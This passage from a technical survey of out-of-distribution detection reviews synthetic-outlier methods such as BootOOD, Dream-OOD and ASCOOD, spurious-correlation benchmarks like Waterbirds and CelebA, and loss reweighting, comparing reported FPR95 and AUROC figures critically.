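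Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, fill the space between classes more simply, by blending the feature vectors of two images from different classes. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The feature vectors of each class gather at the class mean, and the means lie at the same distance $m$ from the overall centre and at equal angles to one another. With $K$ classes and a blending proportion $\lambda$, the distance of a blend of two class means from the centre is

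$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big)}$$

For ten classes, an even blend is at $0.67m$. BootOOD trains a small extra network to place blends closer to the centre than ID vectors, at several target distances, and penalizes blends that point in the direction of any class. At test time, it uses an ordinary scoring rule without the extra network.

BootOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 92.40% on CIFAR-10, 83.09% on CIFAR-100 and 84.16% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The best post-hoc methods in the comparison reached 91.52% on CIFAR-10 and 81.56% on CIFAR-100.

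BootOOD's results are stronger than the evidence for its explanation of them. The method is meant to make OOD feature vectors shorter, and on CIFAR-10 their length was the best scoring rule. But on CIFAR-100, length gave an AUROC of 43.09%, worse than guessing, and the reported result uses the entropy of the predictions instead. The printed algorithm also scales every blend to length 1 and picks its target distance at random, which discards the difference in length that the formula describes.

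Wang and colleagues also claim to beat outlier exposure that uses real images on CIFAR-100. But their FPR95 was 51.03%, while Wan and colleagues reported 30.73% for the uniform target on near-OOD images with the same architecture.

### Dream-OOD: decoding feature vectors into images

People can't tell what a feature vector represents by looking at it. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Dream-OOD, a method that turns sampled vectors into images with Stable Diffusion. This model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical representation of a text prompt.

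A prompt such as "jellyfish" produces a jellyfish, but it is hard to describe in words something that lies just outside the class. Dream-OOD gets around this by putting images and class names into the same space. It trains an image encoder with the loss

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t)}$$

where $z$ is the image's feature vector scaled to length 1, $\mathcal{T}(y)$ is the diffusion model's representation of the name of class $y$, and $t$ is a temperature of 0.1. Only the encoder changes, so images of jellyfish move towards the fixed representation of the word. Dream-OOD then samples vectors around the boundary points as NPOS does and gives them to the diffusion model in place of a class name. As the spread of the sampling increases, the pictures drift from jellyfish towards other things. Too large a spread produces outliers that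 are too easy to be useful.

In Dream-OOD, Du and colleagues generated 1,000 outlier images for each of 100 ImageNet classes and used them to train a ResNet-34 with a loss like that of VOS. Dream-OOD's average FPR95 was 38.76%, compared with 44.00% for NPOS, 49.02% for VOS, and 41.17% for ReAct, the best post-hoc method, which uses no outliers. On textures, however, Dream-OOD did much worse than NPOS, with an FPR95 of 53.99% compared with 8.98%.

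In the earlier test with CLIP, NPOS had an FPR95 of 5.76% on a 100-class ImageNet task with the same four sources of OOD images. Most of the difference between 5.76% and 44.00% probably comes from what CLIP had already learned from other data.

An alternative is to prompt the diffusion model with the names of classes outside the training set. Du and colleagues tried this with the other 900 ImageNet classes and got an AUROC of 87.84%, against 92.02% for Dream-OOD. The maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network also did better, at 90.01%. This is surprising because varied real images work well as outliers. It would be useful to know whether real photographs of the same 900 classes would have done better in this setup.

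### Skipping the decoder

Generating and using Dream-OOD's images for CIFAR-100 takes about 27 hours in total, according to Gao, He and Pu (2024) in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decodes it into pixels only at the end. Their method, OAL, trains on the latents directly. It uses only 300 of them, which take half an hour to generate, and the training takes another 8.7 hours.

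OAL trains the network to make its ID features statistically independent of the outliers. It also uses distillation, training the network to imitate a larger one that already classifies the ID images well. On CIFAR-100, OAL had an FPR95 of 51.30%, compared with 55.83% for the energy score on an ordinary network.

The outliers seem to have contributed little to this improvement. Distillation alone gave 51.45%, while the outliers without distillation gave 55.93%. The full method reached 47.00% in its best run, but its results varied by about four points between runs.

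Results in this literature depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Three groups tested VOS and NPOS on CIFAR-100 with different networks and test sets, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The figures are average FPR95.

| Tested by | Energy score, no outliers | VOS | NPOS | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (Dream-OOD) | 80.19% | 73.98% | 46.68% | 40.31% |
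| Li and Zhang (HamOS) | 60.86% | 58.55% | 51.41% | 46.68% |
| Gao and colleagues (OAL) | 55.83% | 60.30% | 91.81% | 51.30% |

NPOS is 34 points better than the energy score in the first row and 36 points worse in the last. The scoring rule may explain the last result. Gao and colleagues evaluated every synthesis method with the energy score, which requires logits, but Wang and colleagues note that NPOS trains without a final classification layer. This explanation does not apply to VOS, whose effect ranges from a gain of six points to a loss of more than four.

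### Painting objects into street scenes

Diffusion models can also change part of a real photograph. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used Stable Diffusion to paint them into driving photographs, either over an existing object or on an empty stretch of road, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

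The diffusion model sometimes ignored the prompt and painted another car over a car, or painted no object. A second model, which finds objects described in words, checked each edit and tightened the box around each successful outlier. When an edit had failed, the researchers restored the original object or discarded the box. This step recovered 1,307 cars that would otherwise have been labeled "outlier". The final training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 outliers, which formed an extra class for the object detector.

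Ilyas and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Their best detectors reached 57.6% on real obstacles on roads, compared with 48.5% for the best earlier method. They reached 29.4% on unusual objects in web photographs and 39.2% on Fishyscapes, another street-scene test; the best earlier method had reached 22.7% on both. Performance on familiar objects fell by at most about two points.

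Trained on the same driving photographs, VOS found 16 of 557 road obstacles, while an ordinary detector found 142 and one trained with painted outliers found 474. VOS affects how a detector labels a box it has already drawn, and the detector rarely drew boxes around these obstacles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well VOS works for image classification, where the network labels every image.

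Of the 90 kinds of object on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appeared in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's score by at most 1.5 points. On a test of lost cargo and other small obstacles, removing them lowered another detector's score by 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that did not appear in any test lowered it by 4.1. The benefit therefore does not depend on having seen the test objects, though variety helps. A quarter of the edited images produced most of the improvement.

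### Adversarial changes to GAN images

A generative model doesn't have to come from outside. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, a paper from a 2025 workshop, took about 10,000 outliers from a BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network, that had seen only the ID images. They gave it noise with a higher variance than usual, which produces strange images that belong to no class. (They abbreviate their method to AOE, but it is unrelated to Wan and colleagues' method of that name.)

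Like DivOE, the method alters an outlier's pixels and then trains on the result with the uniform target. It takes only one step, in the direction that lowers the energy of the outlier $x$:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big)$$

The altered image looks no more like an ID image to a person, but its energy is closer to that of ID images.

On both CIFAR datasets, the altered outliers improved detection more than unaltered ones, with either softmax probabilities or energy as the score. Random noise helped less, especially on CIFAR-100. Compared with unaltered outliers, the altered ones lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. They also made the network more robust to deliberate changes to OOD images, which pushed detection with ordinary outlier exposure below chance on some test sets. Botschen and colleagues did not compare their GAN images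 with real outliers, so it is still unclear how much of the gap found in 2018 a better GAN would close.

### What the sampled outliers contain

Methods that sample feature vectors are limited to the features the network has learned. Suppose a network trained on waterbirds over water has learned a single feature equal to the average of "bird" and "water". This feature is 1 for a waterbird on water and 0.5 for both an empty lake and a waterbird on land. Training with an outlier at 0.5 would lower the network's confidence on the empty lake, as it should, but would lower it equally on the waterbird on land.

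Representing the bird and the water as separate features would not solve the problem. Suppose the training images cluster around (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature. The least likely of 10,000 draws is then typically about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. In the most useful direction, that outlier would be at (0.57, 1), a faint bird on water, which is still far from an empty lake at (0, 1). VOS is just as likely to draw (1, 0.57), a clear bird on faint water, and train the network to reject it, because its sampling does not depend on which feature determines the class, in this case the bird. NPOS has the same limitation, since its noise has the same spread in every direction.

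HamOS and BootOOD take outliers from between the classes. The midpoint between a waterbird on water and a landbird on land has half of each bird and half of each background, so the object fades together with its environment, as in MixOE's blends. These examples are simplified, and real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions. The results of VOS and NPOS on Waterbirds and CelebA are a better guide to how much this matters in practice, and a later section covers them.

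A GAN trained on Waterbirds would also learn that waterbirds usually appear with water. Stable Diffusion was trained on images of lakes with and without birds, so it could in principle generate either. However, Dream-OOD does not direct it to keep the lake and remove the bird, and a vector sampled near "waterbird" might equally decode to a strange bird on sand. The street-scene method comes closer to providing the outliers needed to address spurious features, because its outliers appear in the same streets as the familiar objects and the detector cannot identify them from the background alone. The detector could still learn to spot traces of the editing, but its success with real obstacles shows that it learned more than that.

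This ability to separate objects from backgrounds comes from external data, the 5 billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Du and colleagues don't count these images when they describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID images and their class names. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich removed the ID classes and possible test images from their outliers, but this would be much harder to do with a diffusion model that has already been trained. Dream-OOD may therefore outperform VOS as much because of Stable Diffusion's training data as because of a better way of choosing outliers.

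## Spurious correlation and the benchmarks that test it

The backgrounds in a set of outliers matter only if classifiers rely on backgrounds. Ming and colleagues studied this reliance in a mathematical model and on three image datasets. Their paper on spurious correlation introduced the split into invariant and environmental features, and in their framework only the invariant features determine whether an input is OOD.

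### Why a classifier can be confident about an empty lake

The model has two classes, $y = 1$ (say, waterbird) and $y = -1$ (landbird). Both kinds of feature follow normal distributions whose means depend on the class:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment $e$, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ can vary. The best classifier for a single environment weights each feature by twice its mean divided by its variance. It therefore uses the background whenever the background carries any information about the label.

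Suppose the bird and the background are each described by one number, $b$ and $w$. Both average 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The log-odds of "waterbird" are then $2b + 2w$. A typical waterbird on water, with $b = w = 1$, gets a probability of 98%. An empty lake, with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, gets 88%. A waterbird on land, with $b = 1$ and $w = -1$, gets 50%, so a detector based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would flag this bird before the lake. A classifier that used only the bird would give the lake 50% and both waterbirds 88%.

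The theorem generalizes the example. It assumes that the OOD object has no component in the direction that separates the two classes, which excludes near-matches such as the hen. The probability of class 1 is then

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big)$$

where $p$ is a direction in the space of environmental features, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\eta$ is the share of class 1 in the training data. Only the background appears in the formula, so for any level of confidence below 100% some background produces it. In the example, 99% requires $w = 2.3$. If empty lakes vary as much as the lakes behind the training birds, about one in ten is that "watery".

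Ming and colleagues' theorem concerns invariant learning, a family of methods that look for one classifier that is optimal in every training environment. These methods are meant to discard features whose relationship to the label changes between environments. But if there are no more environments than environmental features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some direction $p$ has the same ratio $\beta = p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. A classifier that uses this direction is optimal in all of them and still relies on the background. If the background separates the classes more cleanly than the bird does, a classifier that ignores the bird can even have a lower error than one that uses only the bird.

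The theorem proves that confidently misclassified OOD inputs exist, but not that they are common. Its setup also matches the experiments only loosely. In the model, the background depends on the label within each environment, but in Waterbirds the environments are water and land themselves, so within each one the background is the same for both kinds of bird.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and ColorMNIST

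Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds for classification research. Their program cuts birds out of one photo collection and pastes them onto land and water scenes from Places. The correlation $r$ is the share of waterbirds on water, which equals the share of landbirds on land. With $r = 0.9$, about 480 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against a mismatched background. The background does not predict the label when $r = 0.5$. Ming and colleagues turned the dataset into a detection benchmark by using land and water scenes without birds as spurious OOD images.

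In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the network classifies hair as grey or not grey, and the spurious feature is gender. In the training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair are men, and the same share of the others are women. The spurious OOD images show bald men, who have the environmental feature (male) but no hair to classify. Later papers often classify hair as blond or non-blond instead, so two results reported on CelebA may come from different tasks.

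In ColorMNIST, the network classifies handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds as zero or one. Zeros usually appear on red or purple and ones on green or pink. The spurious OOD images show other digits on the same four colours.

### Detection as the correlation rises

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on several versions of each dataset and scored the test images with the energy score. The conventional OOD figures are averages over three test sets, including house numbers and scene photographs. For ColorMNIST, the correlation is the share of each digit's images that have one of its two usual colours.

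| Training set | Correlation | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, conventional OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 50% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 70% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| ColorMNIST | 90% | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| CelebA | 70% | 70.2% | 12.1% |
| CelebA | About 80% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

Spurious OOD images were harder to detect than conventional ones in every row, and a stronger correlation generally made both harder to detect. The network's predictions support the explanation. It classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, and 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. Accuracy on ID images hardly revealed the problem, falling only from 96.9% to 94.7% on Waterbirds as the correlation rose from 50% to 90%.

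The Waterbirds figures are weaker evidence about the effect of correlation than they appear. FPR95 on empty scenes was already 60% when the background did not predict the label, so most of the difficulty came from something else, probably the backgrounds that the OOD images shared with the training images. Raising the correlation to 90% added 14 points to FPR95 for spurious OOD but 32 for conventional OOD. The empty-scene results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points over four runs.

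Generating the dataset adds more noise. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, could not at first reproduce Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds numbers, then found that the random seed of the program that pastes the birds made some copies of the dataset much harder than others. Each correlation strength requires a new copy, so the seed may account for part of any difference between the Waterbirds rows. The ColorMNIST results are more convincing because the rise from 5% to 30% is large compared with the variation between runs.

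### Which scoring rules resist best

Ming and colleagues also compared five scoring rules at a high correlation (90% for ColorMNIST, 70% for Waterbirds and about 80% for CelebA). ODIN is a variant of MSP that divides the logits by a temperature and slightly changes the image to raise the network's confidence. The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to each class's feature vectors, much as VOS does, and measures the distance to the nearest class. The Gram score checks whether the same features are active together as on training images.

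| Scoring rule | ColorMNIST, spurious | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, conventional | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0% | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 38.1% | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 30.5% | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram | 4.3% | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

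The two feature-based rules nearly solved conventional OOD detection. On spurious OOD, the Gram score was best for digits and birds, but its FPR95 was 58% on empty scenes, and no rule got below 71% on bald men. An unfamiliar environment is easy to detect in feature space, but spurious OOD inputs have a familiar one.

Zhang and Ranganath found that as the correlation rose, MSP got steadily worse on spurious OOD, in some cases falling to chance level or below. The Mahalanobis score was more stable but still poor, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than MSP even when the correlation was strong. Zhang and Ranganath used only the last layer of features, whereas Ming and colleagues combined all layers, which requires some OOD images for tuning.

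Two later papers disagree even more about the Mahalanobis score. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) tested it on networks trained on Waterbirds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) used a pretrained ResNet-50 without changing its features. The table shows results for empty scenes.

| Tested by | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
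|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | 74.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Regmi | 60.4% | 93.6% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | 87.9% | 49.2% | 62.3% | 90.2% |

How well feature-based rules resist spurious correlation seems to depend on where the features come from, so the general claim that they resist it better than output-based rules is too strong. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds usually made detection worse, especially for feature-based rules, but that raising the correlation from 50% to 90% hurt output-based rules more.

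### Reweighting the training images

When the background predicts the label, one remedy is to change the training data so that it no longer does. Ming and colleagues tried five invariant-learning methods, which helped little. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was 74.2% with ordinary training and between 70.8% and 73.8% with the five methods.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that these methods failed because Ming and colleagues used the backgrounds as environments. If one environment contains only water and the other only land, doing well in one doesn't constrain how the classifier behaves in the other. One of the five methods, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group of images. It can counter a spurious correlation if each combination of bird and background is its own group, but the software Ming and colleagues used groups images by background alone.

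Zhang and Ranganath instead multiply each training image's loss by a weight. For an image with label $y$ and background $z$, the weight is

$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

Suppose 1,000 training images contain 450 waterbirds on water, 50 waterbirds on land, 450 landbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. Waterbirds appear in half of all the images, but in 90% of those with water and 10% of those with land. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and a waterbird on land gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Each of the four groups then counts as much as 250 unweighted images. On the weighted data, a classifier that used only the background would be right half the time, the same as guessing.

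Reweighting makes the classifier robust only if the training set contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. In this example, 100 images carry half the total weight, and if every waterbird were on water there would be nothing to reweight. The method also requires knowing what the spurious feature is, but it does not always require labels for it. When Zhang and Ranganath used the outer border of each Waterbirds image as a stand-in for its background, detection was about as good as with the true background labels.

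On Waterbirds with a correlation of 70%, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on empty scenes from 82.1% to 86.9%. The best invariant-learning method reached 82.9% in Ming and colleagues' tests. The standard errors were about 1.6 points over four runs, so the gain is probably real, though modest. Reweighting also improved MSP on all three of Ming and colleagues' datasets.

Reweighting also improved classification when the correlation was strong. Zhang and Ranganath measured accuracy on test sets in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. At a correlation of 90%, reweighting raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The effect was clearest on their own set of coloured digits, in which the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time and the colour 90%. With ordinary training, the network was right 48.9% of the time, as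 expected if it used only colour. Reweighting raised this to 75.9%, about the highest accuracy possible from the digit alone.

Reweighting changes how the network uses the background more than what it knows about it. A separate model could still predict the background from the feature vectors almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 92.7% compared with 93.5%. This matters for rules such as the Mahalanobis score, which treat all features alike. For these, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the combination of features and label:

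$$I\big(z;\, r(x), y\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid r(x), y)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Here $r(x)$ is the feature vector, and the expectation is over the reweighted data. A second network, retrained after every step of the main network, estimates how well the features and the label together predict the background.

The penalty includes the label because some features predict the background only in combination with it. Suppose a feature is 1 when the bird matches its background and 0 otherwise. In the reweighted data, it is 1 for half of the images with water and half of those with land, so it can't predict the background on its own. But if an image is known to show a waterbird, the feature determines the background. Applying the penalty to the original data would not work, because there the bird itself predicts the background and the network would have to discard information about the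 bird.

The penalty reduced the AUROC for predicting the background to 74.5% and generally improved the Mahalanobis score on spurious OOD. But it hurt detection with the wrong scoring rule. On Waterbirds with a 90% correlation, MSP's AUROC on house numbers was 91.5% after ordinary training, 96.3% after reweighting, and 69.8% after reweighting with the penalty.

Reweighting is a rival to outlier exposure that uses no outliers. It needs images of waterbirds away from lakes, whereas outlier exposure needs images of lakes without waterbirds. Reweighting removes the cause of high confidence on empty lakes, but its loss does not train the network to be uncertain about them. Outliers could do that even if every training waterbird were on water. The two methods could be combined, since reweighting changes the weights of the ID images and outlier exposure adds a loss term for outliers.

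### What the older benchmarks miss

In Waterbirds, every ID image contains a pasted bird, while the spurious OOD images are unedited photographs, so a detector could tell them apart by traces of the pasting without recognizing birds. Pasting other objects, such as boats, onto the OOD scenes would control for this and would also match the inputs that motivate the benchmark.

Empty scenes may also be too easy to detect for a network that has already learned to recognize birds. Zohrabi and colleagues measured the distance from each image's feature vector to its nearest training vectors, the same kind of distance that NPOS uses to find boundary points. With features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and without outliers or fine-tuning, this method had an FPR95 of 4.8% on Waterbirds at a correlation of 90%. A CLIP-based detector that compares images with class names, and does not use the Waterbirds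 training set, reached 5.9%. A method that trains its network on Waterbirds therefore needs a very low FPR95 to justify the training.

CelebA has the opposite problem. The nearest-neighbour rule had an FPR95 of 94.4% there, hardly better than random scores. Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA's labels are unreliable, and two of their detectors did better with a small part of the training set than with all of it. The task is also odd because the bald men used as outliers are, in an ordinary sense, not blond, and so fit the catch-all "non-blond" class.

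Zohrabi and colleagues added three harder or more realistic benchmarks:

- UrbanCars is also a composite. It has two classes, city cars and country cars, and two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. Of roughly 4,000 training images per class, only 10 have both features reversed. The OOD images show the background and the object without the car.
- Animals MetaCoCo contains 31,625 real photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. Each test holds out two kinds of animal, which appear in the same settings as the other 24.
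- Spurious ImageNet consists of real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. It covers 100 ImageNet classes, and its creators chose images that classifiers consistently get wrong.

Their own detector, SPROD, handles spurious features without needing labels for them. It averages the feature vectors of each class into a prototype, then assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. A waterbird assigned to the landbird prototype probably has a land background, so SPROD gives such images a separate prototype. It then reassigns each class's images to the closest of that class's prototypes and recomputes the averages. The score is the distance to the nearest prototype. The table shows AUROC on spurious OOD data, with all results using the same pretrained features.

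| Training set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

The Mahalanobis score beat MSP by a wide margin on the two composite datasets, but MSP won by 17 and 25 points on the two sets of real photographs with many classes. The number of classes seems to be part of the reason. When Zohrabi and colleagues passed SPROD's distances through a softmax, detection became much worse on the two-class datasets but only a little worse on the others. With two classes, a softmax probability depends only on how much closer the image is to one class than to the other, so an image far from both can still get a high score.

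Results on Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore not carry over to classifiers with dozens of classes, particularly for outlier exposure with the uniform target, which acts on those same probabilities. Both benchmarks also test a single spurious feature that the researchers knew in advance. Animals MetaCoCo is closer to real deployment, but its correlations occur naturally, so researchers cannot vary their strength to measure their effect.

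## Outliers made by erasing the object from a training image

A program that erased the bird from a training photograph of a waterbird on a lake, but kept the lake, would create an outlier with the training set's own spurious feature, without anyone having to collect photographs of empty lakes. In the earlier notation, where an image is $\tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_{\text{env}})$, such a program destroys $z_{\text{inv}}$ and leaves $z_{\text{env}}$ unchanged.

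Erasing the object is difficult because training images have labels but no outlines showing where the objects are. Methods differ in how they find the object and what they put in its place.

### Inpainting and whole-image corruption

Kirby and BackMix, two earlier methods that Regmi cites as similar to ASCOOD, remove the key regions of an image and fill the gap with plausible background, a process called inpainting. If the object were on a lake, good inpainting would leave an empty lake. Regmi argues that removing the object is not enough, because an outlier should also be hard for the network to distinguish from an in-distribution image. But Regmi's comparison covers more than 30 methods without including Kirby or BackMix, so it doesn't establish that ASCOOD's outliers work better than inpainted ones.

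Ma and colleagues avoid having to find the object by corrupting the whole image. Their method, Pseudo-Outlier Exposure (POE), uses the uniform target on training images altered in one of four ways:

- Jigsaw cuts the image into six to eight patches and shuffles them.
- Invert replaces each value $v$ in some of the colour channels with $1 - v$.
- Mosaic blurs the image until nobody can recognize what it shows.
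- Speckle adds to each pixel a random fraction of its own value, so that 0.40 might become 0.60, and caps the result at 1.

Ma and colleagues point out that the corruption must change what the image shows. Otherwise the network has to recognize a cat in one image and be unsure about the same cat in another, which can lower accuracy and, with it, OOD detection performance. The invert and speckle corruptions may not do this, since a cat in inverted colours still has the shape of a cat.

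POE reportedly matches or beats outlier exposure with real images, but only for networks trained on tiny distilled datasets. Detection is poor in that setting even with outliers. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, distilling outliers along with the training images lowered the false positive rate from 91.62% to 75.49%. None of the four corruptions separates the object from its background; a jigsaw of a waterbird photograph, for example, rearranges pieces of the lake as well as the bird.

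### The gradient as a map of the object

ASCOOD (Approach to Spurious, fine-grained and Conventional OOD Detection) finds the object with the network it is training. For a training image $x$ of class $c$, it computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to every pixel value:

$$G = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

A large entry, positive or negative, means that a small change to that pixel value would change the logit a lot. ASCOOD keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes, usually the top 10%, and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies the result, $G_{\text{inv}}$, by a constant $\alpha$ and adds it to the image:

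$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}$$

ASCOOD trains the network on the original image with its correct label and on $x'$ as an outlier with a uniform target. It makes new outliers for every batch, so they change as the network changes.

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and the gradient is (3, −2, 0.1, −0.1). If ASCOOD keeps the half of the gradient that is largest in magnitude and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the outlier is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5). Only the two influential pixels change, while the other two stand for the background.

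The method assumes that the largest gradients fall on the object, but they fall on whatever the network currently relies on. Regmi acknowledges that early in training this could be almost anything. If the network relies on the lake, many of the largest gradients may fall on the water.

The cut-off seems to matter little. In the preprint, Regmi tried several cut-offs on the two fine-grained datasets of aircraft and car photographs. Keeping the whole gradient gave an FPR95 of 48.45% on Aircraft and 43.00% on Car, compared with 47.94% and 40.76% when keeping only the top 10%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The gradient is small over most of the image, so masking the small entries changes little. Using the gradient of the softmax probability instead of that of the logit also gave similar results.

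### Why the sign of the gradient matters

Subtracting the gradient would damage the image just as much as adding it. In the four-pixel example, subtraction gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5), and each influential pixel has moved by the same distance as before. The difference is in the logit. For small changes,

$$z_c(x \pm \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}) \approx z_c(x) \pm \alpha\, \lVert G_{\text{inv}} \rVert^2$$

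so addition raises the true class's logit by about $0.1 \times (9 + 4) = 1.3$ and subtraction lowers it by the same amount. The network is likely to be unsure about the second image anyway, so the uniform target has little left to correct. The first image has lost some of its detail but looks even more like its class to the network, which makes it a harder outlier.

The table compares three ways of altering the same training images. The first row shows an ordinary network with the scoring rules that Regmi chose for ASCOOD, Relation for cars and NNGuide for aircraft. Both are post-hoc rules that compare an image's features with those of the training images.

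| Outliers | Car, FPR95 | Car, AUROC | Aircraft, FPR95 | Aircraft, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 86.77% | 52.23% | 85.13% |
| Influential pixels shuffled | 63.84% | 85.38% | 47.98% | 83.87% |
| Gradient subtracted | 60.20% | 86.27% | 50.15% | 83.64% |
| Gradient added | 40.76% | 91.86% | 47.94% | 89.75% |

On Car, the outliers helped only with addition, and subtraction did worse than using no outliers. On Aircraft, the FPR95 values for addition and subtraction differ by only 2.2 points, while each varied by about 5 points between runs. The six-point difference in AUROC is much clearer. Addition also gave higher accuracy than subtraction, by 2.2 points on Aircraft and 0.6 on Car.

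These results support adding the gradient but not necessarily Regmi's explanation, which requires $\alpha$ to be both small and large. The logit is certain to rise only if the change is small, but destroying the object takes a large change. The best value of $\alpha$ also varied from 0.1 on Aircraft and Car to between 30 and 300 on Waterbirds. (Elsewhere, the preprint's appendix gives 1 for Aircraft and Car.) These values are not directly comparable because the size of the gradient differs between networks. But the preprint shows altered images only for Waterbirds, so it is unclear whether the altered aircraft still looked like aircraft. If they did, the improvement did not come from erasing the object, and the network instead learned to be less confident about slightly changed pictures of familiar aircraft.

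### Shuffled pixels and noise

Regmi uses adding the gradient for only four of the seven datasets. The others have simpler outliers:

| Training set | How ASCOOD makes the outliers | Share of pixels changed | Weight of the outliers, $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and Car | Adds the gradient | 10% | 1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Adds the gradient | 10% | 1 |
| Waterbirds | Adds the gradient | 10% | 0.1 |
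| CelebA | Adds Gaussian noise | All | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shuffles random pixels | 20% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shuffles influential pixels | 10% | 5 |

Shuffling moves the chosen pixels to one another's positions, which keeps their colours but breaks up the shapes. To rank the pixels by influence, ASCOOD sums $e^{G}$ over each pixel's three colour channels. A pixel with the gradient (2, 0, 0) scores 9.4, one with no gradient scores 3, and one with (−2, 0, 0) scores 2.1. Unlike ranking by magnitude, this makes pixels that count strongly against the class the last to move, even though the network is just as sensitive to them as to pixels that count equally strongly for it.

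For CIFAR-10, ASCOOD shuffles about 205 of the 1,024 pixels regardless of where the object is, and a person could probably still recognize many of the resulting images. Gaussian noise also affects the object and the background equally. Good results with these variants suggest that damaged training images make useful outliers, as Ma and colleagues also found, but they provide little evidence about whether erasing the object helps.

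### The gradient of the outlier loss

Regmi trains on the outliers with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $U$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, but it depends on the order of the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The paper writes out $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, and its Proposition 1 states that the gradient with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. That is the gradient of the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$. Since the derivative of $\log p_j$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - p_k$ if $j = k$ and $-p_k$ otherwise,

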